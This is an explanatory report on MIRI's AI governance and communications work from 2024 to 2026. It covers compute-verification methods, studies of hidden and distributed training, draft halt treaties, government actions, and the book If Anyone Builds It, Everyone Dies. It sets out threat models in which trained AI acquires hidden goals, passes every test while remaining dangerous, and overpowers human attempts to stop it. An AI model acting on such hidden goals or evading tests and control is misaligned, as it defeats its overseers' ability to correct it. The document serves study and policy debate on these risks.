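A matching fingerprint proves that the right model was tested, but not that the model is safe, because capability evaluations have the limits that Barnett and Thiergart described.

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates of how soon the main methods could be ready.

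| Method | Time needed | What the inspected country gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Under 1 year | Chip locations and access to buildings |
| Joint monitoring of data center exits | Under 2 years | Continuous outside monitoring |
| Location signals from chips | 2–4 years | Approximate locations |
| Limits on connections between chips | Under 1 year | Physical access and some permitted uses |
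| Re-running parts of the log | 1–5 years | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted facility |
| Secure processors that monitor chip use | 2–5 years | Some control over its own hardware |
| Matching model fingerprints | 1–4 years | Little, if the hardware is secure |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Under 1 year | Access to staff |

Scher and Thiergart concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon. Most of the methods required years of development, but giving inspectors more access can replace the missing technology. For example, an inspector who may read all the code doesn't need a secure chip to report on it. Their conclusion therefore depends on governments accepting very intrusive inspections, and Scher and Thiergart assumed the political will for that without arguing that it would appear.

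They also did not expect these methods to withstand superintelligent AI. They worried that highly capable systems would make the most sophisticated cyber operations, which today each take about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, much more common. This concern is more immediate now that OpenAI's models have broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

### Other studies of verification

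Wasil and colleagues had published a broader survey three months earlier, covering ten methods in three groups: those a country can use alone, such as satellites and financial intelligence; those that need the other country's permission; and those built into chips. They were more hopeful than Scher and Thiergart about detecting hidden data centers from outside, and called infrared imaging particularly promising because computing produces so much heat. Scher and Thiergart thought such searches might help, but that a verification system could not rely mainly on them. Wasil and colleagues accepted that energy readings might reveal only large violations, so the two studies differ mainly in emphasis.

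In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a more optimistic report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They concluded that countries could verify rules on data center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. They were most hopeful about devices placed around the chips, such as in network equipment, which might take only months to design, build and deploy. They were less hopeful about adding new features to the chips themselves, because a country cannot inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They also thought interviews and whistleblowers were too unreliable to support an agreement on their own, while Scher and Thiergart considered them critical in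 the near term.

Neither study is fully independent of MIRI's team. Barnett co-wrote the first, though it lists him as independent, and Scher co-wrote the second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper with no MIRI author, is a better outside check. It draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely separate layers of verification, any of which might eventually be enough. One uses features in the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues warned that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their cautious optimism does not apply to the much smaller clusters that MIRI's team later proposed to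 control.

### From research agenda to draft agreement

In the 2024 report, the team took no position on what countries should agree to. It took one in May 2025 in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, where Barnett and Scher (2025) described four scenarios, rated the risks of each, and set out about 400 research questions under them. In the scenario they favored, countries build an off switch and later use it to halt frontier AI development. In the others, the US government races to control AI worldwide, companies continue with little regulation, or countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

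| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgments, and they are too favorable to the halt. Barnett and Scher listed the difficulty of achieving a halt as a separate drawback, so the low ratings apply only to a halt that succeeds. A failed attempt could leave the world in one of the other three scenarios.

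In November 2025 the team published the full text of a possible treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban threshold is a hundredth of the 10^26 figure in the team's 2024 letters to US agencies, and lower than the compute used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24). People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

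The draft would also restrict research that makes frontier AI more capable, because better training methods make any fixed compute limit less effective. MIRI had made the same point to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Scher and colleagues warned that without such restrictions, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and the coalition could go as far as disrupting their projects. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues accepted that the United States would lose its lead in AI, that inspections might expose secrets and that industry would bear large costs. They proposed starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency measures, because the political will for the full agreement did not exist.

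### Distributed training, hidden training and research

Six months later a colleague found a weakness in the draft. The 16-chip limit was meant to stop developers from combining many small clusters into one large project. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such projects with clusters no larger than the draft allows and connections as slow as home internet. The hardware would cost about $1.6M for a run of 10^24 operations (the draft's limit), $31M for 10^25 and $3.8B for 10^26.

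Rahman estimated that the largest of these runs would be very inefficient, producing a model only as good as one trained in a single place with about a fifth of the compute. But a government could easily afford $1.6M, so the draft's lowest ban is also the easiest to break. The result confirms the 2024 report's warning about distributed training and weakens its case for limiting connections between chips, since training can now tolerate much slower connections. It strengthens the case for tracking individual chips, which Rahman recommended along with whistleblower programs, forensic accounting, and registration rules based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. The result affects the Oxford conclusions less because Harack and colleagues had already assumed that distributed training would work.

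A second paper, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), is more encouraging for verification. They tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power draw, which don't expose a model's code, data or weights. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier correctly separated training from other work 98.2% of the time. They then spent five rounds disguising training runs and improving the classifier. On kinds of disguise it had not seen, it caught at least 90% of runs for 15 of the 20 kinds, but between 43% and 87% for the hardest.

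This is better than Scher and Thiergart had feared, since they had expected a state to defeat such measurements easily. However, the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of honest jobs in the basic test, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight data center chips at once. Against a government, their method also depends on hardware that cannot report false readings. Scher and Thiergart identified this security problem in 2024, and it remains unsolved.

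Limits on research may be harder to check than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that, for now, researchers need compute to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors can monitor chips and interview a fairly small group of experts. The paper also forecasts that AI will automate much of this research, which would make interviews less useful.

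Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argued that governments could lose all ability to restrain AI if chips spread too widely, training methods became efficient enough, or someone released a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments may not be able to tell when they have passed the point of no return, so Barnett advised them to act early, with measures that are relatively undemanding now. The argument supports the 2024 report's call to begin development early, but it also means that the several years the report estimated for development may be too long.

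### Objections to a verified halt

One objection is that governments cannot control computing at all. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and controlling it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. The team replies that frontier AI still depends on specialised chips from a narrow supply chain. Given Rahman's results, that reply is weaker for small training runs than for the largest ones, and better training methods will weaken it further.

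Others would prefer to pause later, when the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answered that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. This is a strong argument for preparing early, but it is less decisive about when to stop, because stopping too soon also has drawbacks, including the loss of benefits from AI that would otherwise have been built.

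Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimated that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. If Raschka's December 2026 estimate is right that the best Chinese open model is about three months behind, a US pause would now gain even less.

Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues conceded the risk and suggested narrow powers and shared control. They thought the present course was worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. But the team thinks developers are unlikely to solve alignment in time, so by its own account this is not the most likely outcome of racing. Its case for the surveillance depends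 mainly on the risk of extinction, and readers who think that risk is small have much less reason to accept the surveillance.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. *Reason* reported in November 2026 that Casar now considers a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*).

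Three other proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI without banning it, according to *Transformer*'s *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what MIRI wants because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law, and no American law could stop developers in China by itself.

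The Trump administration has no general limit on frontier AI, but it has stopped particular models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government can therefore take a model off the market quickly, but it is much harder to prove to a rival country that nobody is training a new one.

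China's economic planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to *ifeng*'s *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This warning is close to MIRI's concern, but an essay does not commit the government to a halt.

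International negotiations on autonomous weapons, a related subject, have been slow. At a UN arms conference that November, governments agreed to start drafting rules after 13 years of discussion, *The Science Diplomat* reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They gave experts two years to write the text and left open whether it would be legally binding.

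## Media appearances, staff and the Yudkowsky–Soares book

The governance team's plans for verification depend on governments that want a halt, and persuading them was the job of MIRI's communications team. In the communications strategy that MIRI published in May 2024, the communications team's manager, Gretta Duleba, gave the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late. She expected the usual political process to reduce any strong bill to a weak compromise. She thought politicians would pass strict enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI "will kill everyone, including their children".

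### The May 2024 plan

Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Some of them cannot judge the technical claims, so she also wanted to reach the advisers they consult, especially those with national security backgrounds. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please voters. She did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think she had to. She still wanted to keep arguing with technical readers because only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

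Several people had told Duleba that MIRI should be more diplomatic, and she gave three reasons for ignoring them. First, many other groups already worked through coalitions and compromise, and some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public, so nobody was filling the candid role. Second, she said audiences know when someone is manipulating them and have grown numb to it. Third, and most important to her, she thought people would support something as drastic as a halt only if they heard the full case for it. She accepted that some people might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it for a while.

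The plan relied on rock and wave content each leading people to the other. A newcomer might hear about the danger on a talk show (wave), look up MIRI's website or a book (rock), then follow its newsletter or social media accounts (wave) and keep seeing reminders. Duleba found gaps almost everywhere in this cycle and decided to start with the rock content, which stays useful longest. She listed three projects: a new website, "a short, powerful book for general audiences", and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out.

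She also said the team would not organise protests, build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, or try to make Yudkowsky more famous. MIRI already depended too heavily on his time and energy, and Duleba hoped to find another spokesperson.

### Whether certainty costs credibility

The most damaging objection to this plan is that MIRI, though right to be frank, is far too sure of itself. One LessWrong reader, who had spent at least a hundred hours following Yudkowsky's reasoning, thought near-certainty of doom was unreasonable for such a theoretical claim. The reader added that it sounds crazy and takes a long time to defend, so opponents can mock the estimate and ignore everything else. The reader suggested that MIRI instead tell people that some experts put the risk at 99% and others at 1%, so nobody knows whether building superintelligence is safe. The reader thought this would alarm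 most people enough, and that it is true whichever experts are right.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI represents only itself and would be bad at reporting expert opinion neutrally. The employee said that MIRI's leaders are sure, so it would be dishonest for them to claim to have doubts, and added that drafts then in progress did cite experts with lower estimates. The employee was defending MIRI's honesty, but the reader had not asked MIRI to hide its view. MIRI could give its own estimate along with the range of other people's estimates, and none of Duleba's three reasons counts against doing so.

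Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of the governance team) questioned the basis for the certainty in a LessWrong reply to MIRI. He put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20% and complained that MIRI relied on analogies and made almost no predictions about what would happen before the disaster. He argued that a theory strong enough to justify shutting down a whole field should also make predictions that people can check in advance.

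Other readers answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps toward it. Nobody can foresee the moves of a top chess program, but it will certainly beat a human. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. Barnett replied that physicists and chess players have strong evidence about how such processes end. The chess comparison also assumes that AI and humanity will be opponents in a contest only one can win, which is much of what MIRI has to prove.

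Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team later wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made a better defence. He pointed out that MIRI's theory and its more optimistic rivals predict much the same events until it is too late, so the lack of a test counts equally against both. That is fair, but it also means recent events can't have done much to confirm MIRI's view. MIRI's confidence has to come almost entirely from theory, so readers have good reason to take the danger seriously without sharing MIRI's certainty.

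### What the team produced in 2024

Yudkowsky made all three media appearances that Howe highlighted in the April 2025 recap. In June 2024 he joined the AI researcher Joscha Bach, the science communicator Liv Boeree and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for a partly paywalled panel on iai.tv (MIRI, *July 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). In August he briefly explained on PBS News Hour why he expects smarter-than-human AI to cause extinction. In November he talked with Stephen Wolfram on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. According to MIRI (2025), Wolfram said at the end that he was not yet convinced but thought he could be.

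MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that Yudkowsky told Semafor that "AI safety" had come to cover too much, and that preventing AI from killing everyone needed a different name from making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly. He also spoke to Ross Andersen of *The Atlantic* about the recklessness of the leading AI companies, according to MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI wanted to depend less on Yudkowsky, and these interviews did little to further that aim.

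Stewart revived the newsletter in April after a gap of almost two years, and it settled into a roughly quarterly schedule. He also wrote a digest of AI news for MIRI's staff about twice a week and later shared it with other organisations. He and Duleba ran a press office that answered journalists' questions and arranged conversations with documentary makers. Other staff attended conferences, including SXSW and the hacker convention DEF CON.

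The new website missed its 2024 launch date and went live quietly in early 2025, with a plain-language explanation of the problem and a short briefing. MIRI had trouble with web developers and changed its strategy partway through, but Howe thought the writing was the biggest difficulty. The staff had to explain technical ideas with upsetting implications to people who knew little about the subject, while keeping to MIRI's standards of precision, and they made many false starts.

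Howe attributed the modest output to a year of building capacity, as had the colleague who spoke of "revving up". The recap also describes three difficulties that probably contributed. Journalists and podcasters had wanted more interviews in 2023 than MIRI could give, but their interest fell somewhat in 2024. MIRI still had too few spokespeople, a role that was especially hard to fill. The staff also disagreed about what persuades people. Senior staff knew the many ways clever readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group doubted the other's approach. By spring 2024, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything.

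Of these difficulties, the disagreement probably limited output the most. A shortage of invitations or spokespeople can explain why MIRI gave few interviews, but it could publish on its own website at any time. Its staff tried to resolve the disagreement at a retreat in August, then by testing messages and holding long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. Howe wrote that some of them were disappointed with how little they had published, and that in 2025 they planned to err toward publishing before they were fully satisfied. A reader of Roko's post had already suggested a similar approach, steadily releasing simpler material to build an audience before the large projects appeared.

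### New writers and departing researchers

At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Duleba, who had worked there full time since September 2023, and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of MIRI's communications work since 2014. Stewart joined in February. Howe, who had a background in education, and Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer, joined as writers in late April. Toward the end of the year Duleba gave up managing the team to work with Yudkowsky; she later said she had been helping him write, edit and launch the book. Duncan Sabien, already at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

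By December 2025 MIRI counted about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Without those two, the count was about five, roughly the same as a year earlier. Duleba left on good terms in early 2026 and took up technical alignment research.

MIRI was meanwhile ending most of its remaining alignment work. In May 2024 it closed the Visible Thoughts Project, which it had announced in 2021 with a bounty of more than $1M. The project was meant to produce data for training models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI had also hoped the money would attract someone who could run such a project with little supervision, but it found nobody suitable, and the field had moved on by the time the project closed.

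The Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set it up, but had come to doubt that its theoretical work could produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding, before deciding to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, one of its members, wrote that he had been out of work for more than a month and asked the public for donations. He planned to keep studying when a self-modifying AI system will preserve the properties that make it safe. He also wanted to work more openly, because years of secrecy at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out and, he thought, had slowed the research.

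One LessWrong reader found the decision hard to reconcile with MIRI's policy, arguing that a pause is meant to gain time to solve alignment, so MIRI should want to support the people who would use that time. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it. The employee personally thought the programme did more good than harm. The reader's objection is reasonable, because slow theoretical work is unpromising if superintelligence is near but much more promising if governments halt AI for decades. Dropping it makes most sense if MIRI doubted that the halt would come, as Bourgon had said it did.

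Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that the researchers would do better raising their own money and setting their own plans than staying in an organisation with no hope for their work.

### From "a short, powerful book" to a bestseller

By June 2024, MIRI's newsletter had quoted the sentence that became the book's title. Bensinger, arguing against a proposal that the US government race to build superintelligence, had warned: "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." The December update mentioned only a "forthcoming book", and Howe was still keeping the title secret the following April. By July 2025, according to its newsletter *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI was taking orders for the book and described it as its major attempt to warn policymakers and the public. Little, Brown and Company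 published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book is short, as Duleba had planned, and Soares gives its length as about 60,000 words in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers "grow" modern AI rather than writing its behavior line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can tell from the numbers what it is trying to do. Training for good behavior can therefore produce a system with quite different goals, much as evolution selected humans for having children and produced humans who use contraception. A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because it would want the energy and materials they need to live, and it could defeat any attempt to stop it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they would have to succeed with the first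 system powerful enough to defeat humanity, after practising only on weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments must prevent it.

The book reached seventh on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on its hardcover nonfiction list, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI's account of the launch gives no sales total. One reader, citing a question-and-answer session held before publication, put advance orders at about 5,000. MIRI said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. By June 2026 the book had editions in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese.

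### Praise and criticism

*The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put the book on their lists of the best of 2025. MIRI also gathered endorsements from well outside its usual circle, including from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised the Obama administration on nuclear security; and the economist Ben Bernanke. These endorsements are some evidence for Duleba's view that national security people would listen to a blunt message. But not every endorser agreed that extinction is nearly certain. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised a book on "the very real risks of AI", and Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, said the issue was serious and deserved attention.

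By MIRI's own account, some journalists called the book essential and others dismissed it. Clara Collier, reviewing it for *Asterisk*, objected that its case depends on a sudden jump in AI ability that the book does not properly defend. If ability grows gradually, engineers can learn from weaker systems that fail in survivable ways. The book argues that, however slowly ability grows, there will still be a first system capable of defeating humanity, and no earlier test can reproduce that situation. Slow progress would nevertheless give people more warnings and more time to act on them. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were survivable failures, but nobody knows how well their lessons will apply to much stronger systems.

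A LessWrong reader challenged the comparison with evolution, drawing on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The reader argued that animal breeding is a closer comparison because developers, unlike natural selection, choose what to train for. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness over many generations, those humans would probably be friendly, at least within the current range of human abilities. The reader had found no answer to this in the supplement to the book's relevant chapter.

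A MIRI staff member, again speaking personally, replied with the example of a tiger's fur, which is bright orange because the tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection therefore never acted on a color that humans find obvious. The staff member argued that developers likewise shape only the traits they think to test, and that an AI could pass every test while being dangerous in some way nobody measured. The reader answered that neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their training data, so MIRI has to show that the simplest system that passes the tests would be dangerous, not just that many dangerous systems would pass.

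The staff member thought this tendency was real but too weak to solve the problem, and said they were slightly less confident than before. By the end, both agreed that nobody knows how to choose training data that would reliably produce a safe superintelligence. That is a good reason not to build one yet, but it does not show that everyone would die.

The supplement is the "detailed online reference" from the May 2024 plan. Yudkowsky and Soares used it to answer common objections and to publish a draft treaty, which the governance team later developed into its full agreement. The supplement and the website completed the three projects that Duleba had announced about sixteen months earlier.

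### Effects on opinion and policy

Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares about the book drew millions of views, by MIRI's count. MIRI found conversations with policymakers more productive than a year earlier, and several members of Congress told it that the book had influenced their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026, according to a summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125*. This doesn't prove that the book changed any votes, and politicians may have become worried anyway because AI systems were becoming much more capable at the same time.

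MIRI has had more success finding other public faces. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists appearances from the previous quarter, all by Soares or Bourgon. Soares joined a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who closed it by supporting a treaty to ban superintelligence. MIRI also launched AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary, the regular wave content that MIRI lacked in 2024. By covering jobs, privacy and other subjects besides extinction, MIRI hopes to reach people who would not seek out its main argument.

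A survey recorded the audience's views on extinction risk before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard. In its announcement, MIRI said that the talk "made waves" according to the survey, but gave no figures. Even a large change would be weak evidence about the public, because people who attend a book talk are unusually interested in the subject and may change their minds again within weeks. Duleba wrote in her 2024 plan that the effectiveness of different channels was hard to measure, and in December 2025 MIRI still hoped to hire someone to find out which of its arguments worked.
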